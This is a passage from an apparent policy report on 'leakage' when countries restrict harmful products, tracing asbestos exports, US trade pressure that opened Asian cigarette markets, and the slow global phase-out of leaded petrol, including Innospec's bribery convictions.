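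The Soviet Union then broke up, and consumption in Europe, where Virta includes all the former Soviet republics, fell from 2.58 million tonnes in 1990 to 927,000 in 1995. He judges that the break-up reduced consumption more than the European bans did. By 2003 world consumption had fallen to 2.11 million tonnes, less than half the 1980 figure, but the bans account for only part of that decline.

The lost tonnage had not reappeared in Asia either. Virta's figures imply that Asia and the Middle East used about 1.07 million tonnes in 2003, the same as in 1980. APHEDA's *Asbestos Booklet* (2024), from an Australian trade-union aid organisation, reports that Asia's share of world consumption rose from just over 20% in 1990 to 65% in 2020. The share rose mainly because other regions stopped using asbestos, and Asia's own tonnage probably fell. USGS (2025) estimates that the world used 1.1 to 1.4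 million tonnes a year between 2015 and 2024, and 65% of that is roughly 700,000 to 900,000 tonnes.

There were large changes within and around Asia, though. The table below compares Virta's figures for 2003 with Castleman's calculations for 2023, which Kazan-Allen (2025) published in *Global Asbestos Snapshot August 2025*. Laurie Kazan-Allen coordinates the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group. The world figure for 2023 is the sum of the figures for the 13 countries Castleman covered.

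| Country | Use in 2003 (tonnes) | Use in 2023 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 192,000 | 482,000 | +290,000 |
| Uzbekistan | 42,400 | 125,000 | +82,600 |
| Indonesia | 32,300 | 94,400 | +62,100 |
| Thailand | 133,000 | 37,600 | −95,400 |
| Kazakhstan | 174,000 | 15,000 | −159,000 |
| China | 492,000 | 284,000 | −208,000 |
| Russia | 429,000 | 109,000 | −320,000 |
| World | 2,110,000 | about 1,280,000 | about −830,000 |

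Countries where asbestos use rose, including India and, to a lesser extent, Bangladesh and Tajikistan, added about half a million tonnes, while the others cut about 1.3 million. The increases offset a little over a third of the decreases. This share probably overstates leakage from bans, because it assumes that all of India's increase happened because other countries stopped using asbestos. It would understate leakage only if use in India and the other growing markets would otherwise have fallen.

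The largest decreases were in Russia, China and Kazakhstan, which still mine asbestos and have no general ban. Japan, South Korea and Brazil together used only about 126,000 tonnes in 2003, before they banned chrysotile. India's increase was more than twice that amount, so the three countries' bans cannot explain most of it.

These totals cover only raw fibre, so they overstate the decline in rich countries. A country that closes its brake factories and imports asbestos brakes appears to have stopped using asbestos. Estimates for Russia also vary widely. APHEDA puts its consumption in 2022 at 220,000 tonnes, twice Castleman's figure for 2023.

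Four countries now mine nearly all of the world's asbestos. According to the USGS's 2025 estimates, Russia produced about 48% of the 1.24 million tonnes mined in 2023, Kazakhstan 21%, China 16% and Brazil 15%. India mines very little but used nearly 38% of the total, according to Castleman's figures.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are less reliable. Flanagan puts world production at 949,000 tonnes in 2024 and 960,000 in 2025, with Russia's share down to 32%, Kazakhstan and China at 26% each and Brazil at 16%. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (Kazan-Allen, 2026) quotes an unnamed "informed source" who called the low totals "a bit of a mirage" because later data showed Russian output at its usual level. Russia had averaged about 715,000 tonnes a year over the previous five years. If it produced that much in 2024, the world total was about 1.36 million tonnes, and the apparent drop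 of nearly a quarter since 2023 did not happen.

### Canada and Brazil went on exporting

The United States, Canada's main asbestos customer, took 37% of Canadian production in 1970 but 6% in 1990, before most countries had banned asbestos. By 2003 Canada's largest markets were India, Thailand and South Korea. Haynes reports that public pressure had nearly ended asbestos use within Canada by 2010, but the country's last open-pit mine, with about 340 miners, was still exporting to India. Indian campaigners went on hunger strike and wrote to politicians in Quebec, accusing them of racism for selling abroad a product Canadians would no longer use.

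Canadian producers redirected their sales but could not replace what they had lost. Canada exported 1.69 million tonnes of asbestos in 1973, and thirty years later its entire output was 200,500 tonnes. Even if all of that had gone to new customers, it would have replaced only about 12% of the earlier trade. In 2010 Quebec's government was considering a C$58 million subsidy for a new underground mine. Canada's mines have since closed, and the USGS tables no longer list it as a producer.

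Brazil adopted a broader ban but carried it out less fully. Its asbestos industry dates from the late 1960s, and a government investment programme in 1971 helped to raise output from 16,300 tonnes in 1970 to almost 170,000 within ten years. In 2017 the Supreme Federal Court ruled that extracting, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional. Output fell from about 110,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 12,000 in 2019. The only producer, Eternit S.A., then asked the court for permission to mine solely for export, according to USGS (2020).

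Mining resumed in Brazil, which produced 71,200 tonnes of asbestos in 2020, according to USGS (2022). The same report notes that a federal court ordered an immediate stop to mining, processing and exporting in August 2021. Output still reached 188,813 tonnes in 2023, according to IndexMundi, a website that republishes USGS tables, although the Supreme Federal Court had upheld its ruling that February. In August 2024 the state of Goiás passed a law that gives the mining company five years to stop, starting only when the company and the state agree on a plan to close the mine. They had not agreed on one by the end of September 2025.

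Flanagan's figure for Brazil in 2024, 166,890 tonnes, is for export sales. In 2003 Brazil produced about 194,000 tonnes and used 78,400, which left about 116,000 for export. Exports have grown by about 51,000 tonnes, roughly two-thirds of the domestic consumption that ended. This may be leakage, with fibre that Brazilians once used now going to Asia. But Canada and Zimbabwe stopped exporting over the same years, and if Brazil merely took over their customers, its extra exports did not increase world use.

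A country that paused AI training at home while selling AI chips abroad would be in roughly Canada's position in 2010. Brazil's experience shows that even after a ruling extends to production, exports can continue for years if a company, a state government and the courts disagree about how to close the business.

### The campaign for "controlled use"

As their home markets shrank, producers had more reason to keep importing countries from adopting bans. Their main argument was "controlled use", the claim that workers can handle asbestos safely if they follow the right precautions. Canada's asbestos industry and governments jointly set up the Asbestos Institute in Quebec to promote it. Castleman cites a 1988 *Toronto Star* report of a $30 million campaign by the federal and Quebec governments to restore asbestos's reputation. Canada also lobbied against an asbestos ban proposed by the US Environmental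 Protection Agency (EPA).

The companies' own conduct undermined the argument. Castleman cites documents showing that Canadian mining firms agreed in 1977 to remove cancer warnings from asbestos bound for Japan in return for written releases from liability. The minutes of a 1978 meeting of the Asbestos International Association record a preference for the weakest possible labels, "in fear of a possible influence on sales". These documents are stronger evidence than his broader claims about the industry's motives.

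Castleman's best objection to controlled use is that it would require special tools on every building site, because asbestos cement sheds dust whenever a builder saws it. The head of Brazil's environmental agency told him in 1986 that nobody in the country made power tools with dust extraction and that importing them was difficult. Some contractors in the United States were still cutting asbestos-cement pipe with abrasive saws, although federal standards had applied since 1972. Castleman therefore thought that developing countries should ask whether anyone would control the hazard, rather than whether control was possible in principle.

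Canada challenged France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and lost. After three years, the WTO ruled that chrysotile was dangerous, that the evidence did not support claims about controlled use, and that France could keep its ban. Kazan-Allen told Haynes that the French victory led the European Union to ban asbestos in 2005, and every country that joins the EU must now do the same. This is a clear example of a ban spreading, though it spread through a trade ruling and EU membership, without help from cheaper substitutes.

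The industry's campaign to defend chrysotile continued after Canada's decline. Castleman reports that asbestos interests have spent "many millions of dollars" this century on articles defending chrysotile, and that the industry has threatened legal action against doctors in India, Thailand and Brazil. He also suggests that Russian and Kazakh interests may have helped to stop Vietnam from adopting a ban. *The Global Spread of Asbestos* lists "artificially manufactured" controversies over fibre types and sizes among the obstacles to bans. Governments friendly to the industry have also kept chrysotile off the Rotterdam Convention's list of substances that require a warning to importers. If a company lobbies harder abroad because it has lost customers at home, the resulting asbestos use is displacement, but trade data cannot separate it from ordinary demand.

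### Would India and China have used asbestos anyway?

Asian builders were using asbestos long before any country banned it. Virta estimates that consumption in Asia and the Middle East rose from 25,400 tonnes in 1950 to 669,000 in 1970 and passed a million by 1980. China and Japan accounted for most of the growth up to 1970.

China is the weaker case for displacement because it depended little on exporters that had lost Western customers. In 2003 it mined about 350,000 tonnes of asbestos and imported 145,000, mostly from Russia. IndexMundi's *Estimated Asbestos Consumption, by Country, 2011-14* puts Chinese consumption at 638,000 tonnes in 2011 and 507,000 in 2014, and Castleman's figure for 2023 is 284,000. Consumption rose and then fell by more than half, though China had no general ban. If foreign bans had driven Chinese consumption, it should have kept rising as more countries adopted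 them.

The effect of the bans on India is harder to judge. India mined only about 19,000 of the 192,000 tonnes of asbestos it used in 2003, so it relied on the exporters that were looking for new customers. Its consumption more than doubled between 2000 and 2007, when much of Europe was completing its bans. But India was also building quickly, and Haynes reports that substitutes cost 10 to 15% more than asbestos, enough to put off large buyers in poor countries. Indian builders had that reason to choose asbestos regardless of the European bans.

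The bans would have increased asbestos use elsewhere if they made fibre cheaper. Virta describes weak markets and unsold stocks in southern Africa in the late 1970s, and exporters in that position usually cut their prices. A fall in the price of fibre relative to its substitutes after the European bans would be good evidence of leakage, which consumption figures alone cannot establish. Most of India's asbestos roofs would probably exist without the bans, but exporters' search for new markets may have added some and delayed the switch to substitutes.

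Castleman told Haynes that it makes sense for a country to ban asbestos once it reaches a certain level of prosperity, because by then it knows alternatives exist. Japan fits this account. It was among the world's largest consumers in 1970, when it used 319,000 tonnes, but used only 23,400 in 2003, shortly before it announced a complete ban. On this view India is at an earlier stage of the same path, and foreign bans mainly affect how quickly it moves. Richard Lemen, a former deputy director of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, thought American and Canadian bans would have a major effect. He said Russian and Chinese scientists and industry representatives used to ask why they should act when the United States had not.

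### Where the bans stand now

Castleman wrote in 2016 that most of the world's people still lived in countries that used asbestos, and India, China, Russia and Indonesia continue to use it. The United States adopted its rule on chrysotile in March 2024. According to USGS's *Wollastonite* (2026), a summary on a mineral that can replace asbestos, the rule covers the import, manufacture, processing, distribution and commercial use of all asbestos products still in use there. A full ban on imports of raw fibre took effect in May 2024, although the country had imported none since 2022, according to Flanagan's figures.

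The rule could displace almost no asbestos use because little remained. By 2024 American industry used an estimated 115 tonnes of raw fibre, all of it in plants that make chlorine, compared with 803,000 tonnes in 1973. Joseph LaDou, an occupational health specialist at the University of California, attributed more of the American decline to trial lawyers and insurers than to regulators. Patients sued asbestos companies in great numbers, and most insurers stopped covering projects that used the material.

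Most of the chlorine plants that still use asbestos must switch to other materials by 2029, and the rest by 2036. Asbestos gaskets for the disposal of nuclear material may stay in use until the end of 2037. Flanagan cautions that legal proceedings in 2025 may change these dates.

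## How cigarette companies turned to foreign markets

Asbestos producers lost most of their Western customers to bans, lawsuits and insurers. Cigarette makers lost theirs more slowly, because the United States restricted cigarettes without banning them. Congress required a health warning on every pack from the mid-1960s, banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971, and doubled the federal tax to 16 cents a pack in 1982. By the end of the 1980s it had also banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 40% in the mid-1960s to 29% in 1987, according to *Trade and Health Issues* (1990), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress.

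American cigarette exports rose from about 64 billion in 1986 to 142 billion in 1989, and Japan, Taiwan and South Korea bought about 55% of the increase. The cigarette companies kept their factories in the United States and looked for new customers abroad, unlike Amatex, which had moved its asbestos mills abroad to supply its American customers. American farmers also grew more tobacco, with output of the two main cigarette varieties rising 29% and 38% in four years.

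### How Section 301 worked

The most attractive Asian markets were closed. State tobacco monopolies ran the cigarette business in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, and their governments kept foreign brands out with high tariffs, unequal taxes and limits on distribution. American companies had tried for years to get in, with little success. They succeeded through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law that lets the US government act against unfair foreign trade barriers. GAO describes a procedure with four steps:

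1. A company or trade association petitions the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that negotiates trade agreements. USTR can also open a case itself, sometimes on the president's instructions.
2. USTR consults a committee of other departments, including State, Commerce and Agriculture, and decides whether to investigate.
3. It then has up to 18 months to negotiate a settlement with the foreign government.
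4. If the talks fail, the United States can withdraw trade concessions or restrict imports of other goods from that country.

Japan, Taiwan and South Korea all settled before the last step. A government that refused to admit cigarettes risked losing exports of other goods, a serious threat to countries that depended on American customers.

Health officials had almost no part in the process. In February 1988 the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, invited trade and agriculture officials to a meeting entitled "Tobacco Trade Policies". White House officials, USTR and some members of Congress objected that his committee had no authority over trade. He held the meeting under a different title, and the invited officials stayed away. USTR argued that it had no legal basis for refusing to help cigarette makers, because cigarettes were legal at home and abroad. By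 contrast, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a federal agency that insured American investments in developing countries, had adopted a health policy in 1984 and turned cigarette companies down.

### Four markets open

President Reagan ordered the Japanese case in September 1985, when Congress was pressing him to act on the trade deficit. Taiwan signed an agreement less than seven weeks after Reagan told USTR to propose countermeasures, and South Korea signed about four months after the American industry filed its petition. The dates and advertising terms below come from GAO, and the market shares come from *The impact of the cigarette market opening in Taiwan*, by Wen, Cheng and colleagues.

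| Market | Case began | Agreement | Advertising after the opening | Foreign share of cigarette sales, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | September 1985 | October 1986 | No limits in the agreement | 24% |
| Taiwan | October 1986 | December 1986 | Magazines and shops only | 48% |
| South Korea | February 1988 | May 1988 | Limited; none aimed at women or children | 9% |
| Thailand | May 1989 | November 1990 | None | 18% |

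In their Thai petition, the companies asked for the right to advertise and promote cigarettes as well as the removal of tariffs. A newcomer needs to advertise more than an established monopoly does, and the Asian monopolies had advertised little because they had hardly any competition. South Korea had banned nearly all cigarette advertising in 1987, but its 1988 agreement with the United States allowed some.

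Cigarette advertising grew quickly after the markets opened. In a large Japanese television district that includes Tokyo, cigarettes ranked 138th in advertising time in 1983 and 11th in 1989. The monopolies responded with similar marketing. South Korea's monopoly launched brands for women called Lilac, Jade and Rose, while American companies sold Virginia Slims there.

American officials also defended the companies' advertising rights after the agreements took effect. When Japan's finance ministry planned tighter limits on television advertising in 1989, a USTR official asked it to wait, and the ministry phased the limits in over two years. Taiwan proposed a complete advertising ban in 1991. According to GAO's *International Trade* (1992), the US delegation replied that a ban would violate the 1986 agreement and require a "rebalancing" of trade benefits. The chief American negotiator nevertheless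 told GAO that the delegation had not challenged Taiwan's right to ban advertising.

### New smokers or new brands?

Cigarette companies told GAO that advertising only persuaded smokers to change brands. Health campaigners said that it recruited new smokers, especially women and the young. If the companies were right, opening the Asian markets moved profits from Asian monopolies to American firms and did little extra harm. GAO could not settle the question because, although consumption rose in Taiwan and South Korea after their markets opened, incomes were also rising and more women were taking paid work.

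*U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia*, by the economists Chaloupka and Laixuthai, is the best attempt to separate these causes. It uses annual data from ten Asian countries, four of which had opened their markets under Section 301. Its fixed-effects model compares each country mainly with itself over time, so permanent differences in smoking habits, such as those between Japan and Thailand, do not distort the result. The other six countries help show what would have happened without an opening.

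The American share of the four markets rose sharply, mostly because smokers switched from the monopolies' brands. Chaloupka and Laixuthai used their model to simulate 1991 with the markets still closed. Actual consumption per person was nearly 10% higher than in the simulation, so both sides were partly right.

The 10% figure is less certain than it seems. Washington brought the cases amid trade disputes and growing deficits with the four countries, so they were successful exporters whose people were getting richer and could afford more cigarettes. Unless the model fully accounted for that growth, the estimate includes some of its effect. Thailand had barely opened by 1991, so the estimate depends mostly on Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The data end in 1992, according to *The health impact of trade and investment agreements*, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted.

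Japan is an example of how opening a market to foreign cigarettes might raise smoking in a country where it was falling. The proportion of Japanese men who smoked fell from 76.2% in 1975 to 61.2% in 1988. *Framing international trade and chronic disease* summarises a study by Honjo and Kawachi, which found that the decline among adults stalled after the market opened and that smoking increased among adolescent girls. Any stall among men was temporary, since their rate had fallen to 39.3% by 2005 (Satomura, 2014, *Fight against tobacco in Japan, before and after FCTC*).

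Wen and colleagues looked at Taiwan alone, over a longer period. They compared surveys and sales before and after the market opened in 1987.

| Taiwan | 1986 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes per person per year | 1,604 | 1,717 | 1,840 |
| Imported share of legal sales | under 2% | – | 48% |
| Men aged 18 to 25 who smoked | 37.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Women who smoked | 3.6% | 5.1% | – |

Taiwan's cigarette imports grew from about 30 per person in 1986 to about 880 in 2000, while total consumption per person rose by only 236. Even if opening the market caused the whole increase in smoking, almost three-quarters of the added imports replaced Taiwanese cigarettes. These figures leave out smuggled cigarettes, which made up about 15% of the market in the early 1990s.

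This before-and-after design has no comparison country, so it cannot show how much Taiwanese people would have smoked if the market had stayed closed. Its best evidence is that the smoking rate among adult men, which had been falling since the late 1970s, rose by about 6% in relative terms between 1986 and 1990. Incomes had also been rising while the rate fell, so rising incomes alone do not explain the increase well. The evidence on young men is weaker because their smoking rate had been climbing since the 1960s, although more slowly in the 1980s.

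Wen and colleagues also blame the market opening for an increase in betel chewing, which causes oral cancer. Foreign companies sold cigarettes through roadside betel stalls, and the extra trade helped the stalls multiply. But betel consumption per person had already more than doubled between 1980 and 1986, so the opening may have sped up the growth but did not start it.

American companies later lost most of the market that their government had won for them in Taiwan. The United States supplied at least 75% of Taiwan's imported cigarettes in 1987 but only 10% in 2000. Japan Tobacco, the former Japanese monopoly, took much of the business, partly by smuggling. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and British American Tobacco attributed 90% of the cigarettes smuggled into Taiwan in the early 1990s to Japan Tobacco. They had an interest in blaming a competitor, but they made the claim in documents written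 for internal use.

### Thailand keeps its advertising ban

Thailand resisted longer than the others. Since 1966 its government had licensed only the state monopoly to import cigarettes, and the monopoly had imported them only three times. Foreign brands still appeared on billboards. In 1988 the government told the monopoly to stop advertising. The government then accused foreign companies of continuing to advertise, and in February 1989 it banned all cigarette advertising.

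The United States challenged Thailand's import ban under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty system that preceded the World Trade Organization. The GATT panel's report, *Thailand* (1990), sets out both arguments. Thailand relied on an exception for measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. It said that competition was good for most products but bad for cigarettes, because it brought better marketing, possibly lower prices and more smokers, especially among women, only 3.5% of whom smoked. It also said that the United States was threatening $166 million of Thai exports and demanding advertising rights for foreign companies that the Thai monopoly did not have. The United States denied seeking anything beyond equal treatment.

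The American side argued that the ban protected the Thai monopoly's business. The monopoly's sales had risen 7.4% in 1988, and it had ordered machinery to make 10 billion more cigarettes in 1991. The American side also argued that if Thailand was worried about advertising, it could restrict it for everyone.

The panel accepted that smoking was a serious danger and that governments could put health ahead of trade. But it held that a measure was "necessary" only if the government had no reasonable alternative that complied with the trade rules, or at least broke them less. Thailand could instead make companies disclose ingredients, ban harmful ingredients and advertising, and use its monopoly to limit supply and raise prices, so it had to lift the import ban.

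The panel also considered whether a general advertising ban would be unfair to newcomers, since Thai smokers already knew the monopoly's brands. It concluded that even if this was so, Thailand could keep a ban that covered every brand, because "additional advertising rights would risk stimulating demand for cigarettes". Thailand also won on its tax laws, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Thailand* (1990). The Los Angeles Times' *Thailand OKs Cigarette Imports* reported that in October 1990 the government agreed to admit foreign cigarettes with the same taxes, health warnings and advertising ban as Thai ones.

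Ten years later, foreign companies had 18% of the Thai market and 48% of the Taiwanese one. The advertising ban probably helped slow them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because they had only 9% in South Korea, where they could advertise. The ban also did not keep out Philip Morris for good. The company sold nothing legally in Thailand in 1991 but had half the market by 2019, according to *A multi-country analysis of transnational tobacco companies' market share*.

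Market shares also do not measure how many people smoked. The share of Thais over ten who smoked had fallen from 30.1% in 1976 to 25% in 1988, before the market opened. *Trade Liberalization and Tobacco Control* (2014) quotes a study of Southeast Asia between 1999 and 2012 that found "no clear link" between freer trade and consumption. That study is weak evidence that trade had no effect, because it compared tariffs with consumption without adjusting for other influences, and its data began after most of the region's big market openings.

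Taiwan eventually adopted the Thai approach, and in 2009 it banned magazine advertising and giving away cigarettes with other goods. Women's smoking and total cigarette sales then fell, according to *A population study on the time trend of cigarette smoking*. Here too, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the advertising rules from the effects of other changes at the time.

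### Did restrictions at home push the companies abroad?

The openings count as leakage only if restrictions in the United States caused them. GAO thought the companies had gone abroad to help offset falling sales at home, and the timing is consistent with this. American consumption fell by 17% between 1981 and the end of the decade, and the three largest exporters formed their joint export association in 1981. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* also dates the companies' aggressive expansion in the region to the years after smoking began to decline in rich countries.

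But cigarette companies could profit from selling in Tokyo whether or not Americans were quitting. American brands were already on sale in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Indonesia, and the companies had been trying for years to enter the closed markets. The decisive change was a political one in 1985, when the US government, worried about its trade deficit, decided to use its bargaining power to open those markets. The shrinking American market probably made the companies more determined and left them with spare factory capacity, but they would very likely have taken the same opportunity if demand at home had been growing.

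Government restrictions caused only part of the decline at home. The first reason GAO lists is the price of cigarettes, which the companies had raised by more than 200% before tax since 1980.

The internal company documents that Wen and colleagues found describe how to win young Taiwanese smokers and how contraband reached the island. They are good evidence of what the companies did in Asia, but weak evidence of what the companies would have done if American smoking had held steady. The market openings raised consumption by perhaps 10%, and American restrictions were only one reason for the openings, so those restrictions probably caused a good deal less leakage than the growth in exports suggests.

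The US government could have prevented some of the companies' expansion abroad. American law exempted cigarettes from most of the controls on exports of harmful products, so packs bound for other countries did not need a health warning. The cigarette cases are therefore a better guide to what happens when a government's health and trade officials work against each other than to what happens when a government restricts a product and wants the restriction to apply abroad. A government would be repeating the American policy of the 1980s if it kept an AI model off its own market while its trade negotiators pressed other countries to admit it.

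### The tobacco treaty

In 1982, before the Asian cases, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that developing countries ban all tobacco promotion and that rich countries require exported cigarettes to meet the same warning and emissions standards as those sold at home. The recommendations were not binding.

The binding version came in 2003 with the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It outlaws most tobacco advertising and requires or recommends higher taxes, limits on sales to children and an end to terms such as "low tar" and "light" on packs, according to The Examination's *Big Tobacco was forced to stop marketing ‘low tar’ cigarettes* (2024). It works mainly by changing the rules inside each member country, unlike the treaties on trade in hazardous chemicals and waste. If every country restricts advertising, a company gains less by turning to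 another market. The treaty's weakness is that each government has to enforce it against its own tobacco industry, which some governments own.

About 80% of smokers now live in low- and middle-income countries, according to a WHO estimate cited by Ho et al. That share is not proof that smoking moved there from the West, because China, the largest market, was never open to Western companies on any scale. Smoking in China mostly continued from an existing domestic market. The country already made about 29% of the world's cigarettes in 1988. The state monopoly, China Tobacco, still controls 99% of the Chinese market, and in 2023 Chinese smokers consumed more cigarettes than the next 85 countries combined, according to The Examination. South Korean consumption had also been rising since the 1950s, long before American brands arrived, and peaked around 2000, according to *The effect of smoking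 on lung cancer*.

Asian companies have also become exporters. By 2010 Japan Tobacco was the third-largest tobacco company in the world and still largely state-owned, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* by He, Takeuchi and Yano (2010). They examined tobacco industry documents in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, and concluded that the company had a special interest in selling more cigarettes in China. The Japanese government had resisted foreign cigarettes until 1986, but within a few years its own company was pursuing sales in neighbouring countries much as American companies had in Japan.

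### "Low tar" cigarettes in China

The Western practice of marketing "low tar" cigarettes spread to China. From the 1960s, American companies sold them to smokers worried about cancer. Many had tiny holes near the filter that let smoke escape, so testing machines measured little tar, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers, inhaled more deeply or smoked more. The US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that the cigarettes had brought no public health benefit, and in 2006 an American judge ruled that the companies had broken the law by conspiring to hide the risks of smoking. More than 50 countries had banned terms such as "low tar" by 2010.

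In 1999 and 2000, R.J. Reynolds discussed low-tar cigarettes with China Tobacco while defending itself against the American government's lawsuit over them. Reynolds signed a cooperation agreement and gave the Chinese monopoly detailed information on how to test for tar and nicotine. The Examination found the correspondence among documents that tobacco companies had to release in American court cases.

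China Tobacco's low-tar sales rose by 366% in 2011. Chinese smokers now buy about half a trillion low-tar cigarettes a year, a fifth of the country's cigarette sales. Low-tar brands accounted for all the growth in Chinese cigarette sales in 2023, when sales worldwide fell. Packs in China prominently display the number of milligrams of tar instead of the words "low tar", and retailers make the health claims online. This gets around the treaty, which China has joined. China Tobacco is also the industry's regulator, so it has little reason to fear enforcement.

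Reynolds was sharing its knowledge years before the American ruling, so the timing does not suggest that Western bans drove the method to China. Reynolds also did not win the Chinese market by sharing it. But the restrictions on "low tar" labels did not apply to a technique that a competitor had already learned. In a 2018 survey of 19,000 people by China's National Health Commission, only 18% knew that "low tar" cigarettes were no less harmful than others.

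## Why leaded petrol lasted decades longer outside rich countries

Leaded petrol contains a small amount of tetraethyl lead (TEL), an additive that chemists at General Motors first tried in an engine in 1921. TEL raises the petrol's octane, its resistance to "knock", which is badly timed burning that can wreck an engine. American cigarette companies had to break into Asian markets, but leaded petrol was already on sale in every country by the 1970s, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). So when rich countries restricted it, almost nothing moved abroad, and drivers elsewhere kept buying the same fuel.

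### From Japan in 1983 to Algeria in 2021

The dates below for Japan, the United States and the European Union come from *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, a report in the trade magazine Fuels & Lubes. The date for sub-Saharan Africa comes from the EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2007). The lists of remaining countries come from two British articles, Milmo's *Made in Britain* (2013) and *British company still exporting dangerous lead petrol* (2017) by Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit. The figures for 2002 and 2021 are UNEP's.

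| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Japan finishes its phase-out |
| 1996 | The United States finishes, after 23 years |
| 2000 | The European Union finishes |
| 2002 | 117 countries still use leaded petrol |
| End of 2005 | All 49 sub-Saharan countries have stopped refining and importing it |
| January 2013 | Six countries remain: Afghanistan, Algeria, Burma, Iraq, North Korea and Yemen |
| 2017 | Three remain: Algeria, Iraq and Yemen |
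| July 2021 | Algeria confirms that its petrol stations no longer sell it |

The 117 countries burned much less of the world's petrol than their number suggests. Leaded petrol made up more than half of the world market in 1996, according to Fuels & Lubes. By early 2003 about 90% of the world's petrol was unleaded, according to *Africa Accelerates Switch to Unleaded Gasoline* (2003) by ITDP, which promotes sustainable transport. Most leaded petrol had therefore been replaced within about seven years, and the remaining tenth of the world's petrol was spread over many countries, most of them poor.

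### What kept lead in the fuel

Refineries were the main obstacle. A refinery that stops using TEL has to raise octane some other way, either by installing equipment that makes higher-octane petrol or by blending in ethanol or a similar additive. Octel Corp.'s *Form 10-K* (1999), the annual report of the company that then made most of the world's TEL, called lead the cheapest way to raise octane. It predicted that some refineries would never find the investment worthwhile and would keep using lead until falling demand closed them. Octel had an interest in that prediction, but it was telling shareholders how long the business would last, and the prediction proved largely correct over the next twenty years.

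Demand for unleaded petrol also depended on the cars in use. American cars from the 1975 model year onwards needed it because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean exhaust gases, sometimes with a single tankful. Every new car sold in the United States added to the demand. Where most drivers had older cars without converters, few had a reason to ask for unleaded petrol, and petrol stations would have had to pay for new tanks or pumps to supply it.

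Many people also believed that unleaded petrol would damage older engines. UNEP calls this an urban legend and published a study to refute it. Octel nevertheless credited TEL with reducing engine wear in its annual report. The company also held a trademark for Valve Master, a separate additive to reduce wear of the valve seats, which lead was supposed to protect. Even drivers who worried about their old engines therefore had an alternative to lead.

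Governments could have overruled the refineries, but some owned the refineries and would have had to pay for the conversion. Air pollution standards in parts of Africa dated from colonial times.

### How Octel managed a shrinking market

Octel's British subsidiary had made tetraethyl lead (TEL) since 1938. In 1993 it sold more than $540 million of lead additives, about 60% of the world total, from plants in England, France and Italy. The American company Ethyl sold another 30% from a plant in Ontario, Canada. *In the Matter of The Associated Octel Company Ltd* (1998), a complaint by the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, describes a deal in which Ethyl agreed to stop making the additive and Octel agreed to supply it with up to 35,000 tonnes a year to resell. Ethyl closed its plant in March 1994.

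Octel closed its French and Italian works in 1996 and one of its three British TEL plants at the end of 1998. By then it made about 80% of the world's supply, and TEL brought in 79% of its revenue. Volumes had fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, and managers expected them to fall by about 15% a year from then on. They planned "to maximize the cash flow through the decline" and to look for mergers. Octel then bought Oboadler, a German-based group. The FTC counted only three makers left in the world, including these two.

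The bans in rich countries do not seem to have pushed TEL into poor ones, because Octel was closing plants instead of filling its spare capacity with new foreign orders. Nor do they seem to have made TEL cheaper for other countries, as the IPCC describes for fossil fuels when one country cuts its use. Octel told investors that each tonne became more expensive to make, sell and deliver as the market shrank, and it had few rivals to force its prices down. Even in 2017, Octel, by then renamed Innospec, made a profit of $16.2 million on six months' TEL sales of $30.9 million, a margin of 52%. These figures do not track prices over time, but they suggest that early bans made lead more expensive for the countries that still used it, which would have given their refineries some reason to switch.

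### Bribes in Indonesia and Iraq

In at least one country, the company used bribery to keep selling TEL. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, American prosecutors found that between 2000 and 2005 Innospec bribed Indonesian officials to buy more TEL than the country needed. They put the bribes at about $2.9 million and the company's profits from Indonesia at $21.5 million. The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* put the corrupt payments at more than $8.5 million. The judge who later sentenced the managers said nobody could determine the total, because some of the money paid to agents was for legitimate work.

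The U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* describes two phases in Innospec's dealings with Iraq. From 2000 to 2003 its Swiss subsidiary won five contracts worth more than €40 million under the UN's Oil for Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy essential goods while under sanctions. The subsidiary paid or promised at least $4 million in kickbacks and raised its prices by about 10% to cover them. Between 2004 and 2008 Innospec paid or promised at least another $1.5 million in cash and travel to oil ministry officials. In 2006 it also paid $150,000 to keep a competing product out of Iraqi refineries. Milmo reports that the money was meant to make a lead-free additive fail its field trials.

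Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2010, its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London, and the company agreed to pay $40.2 million in all. The judge in London, Lord Justice Thomas, called the British share of the fine "wholly inadequate" but did not want to bankrupt the firm and punish innocent employees. In 2014 another British judge sentenced four managers. Dennis Kerrison, chief executive from 1996 to 2005, received four years in prison, and his successor, Paul Jennings, received two years, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Four sentenced for role in Innospec corruption* (2014).

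The best evidence that the bribes worked is Judge Goymer's sentencing remarks, published in full in *Supersize me* (Vitou and Kovalevsky, 2014). He said that the bribes had directly delayed unleaded fuel in Indonesia, and that the company wanted to prolong a profitable business while it developed a replacement. He said only that the managers intended to sabotage the tests in Iraq, not that they had delayed unleaded fuel there. He did not say how long the Indonesian delay lasted, and he accepted that no country could have switched overnight.

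The lead that Indonesia bought beyond its needs is the closest this history comes to displacement, since a company whose main markets had closed paid bribes for additional sales elsewhere. But those purchases show only that the company sought the sales, not that it would have behaved differently with a healthy market at home. The court cases also covered only two of the 117 countries. Bribery explains part of the delay in those two but much less of the general pattern.

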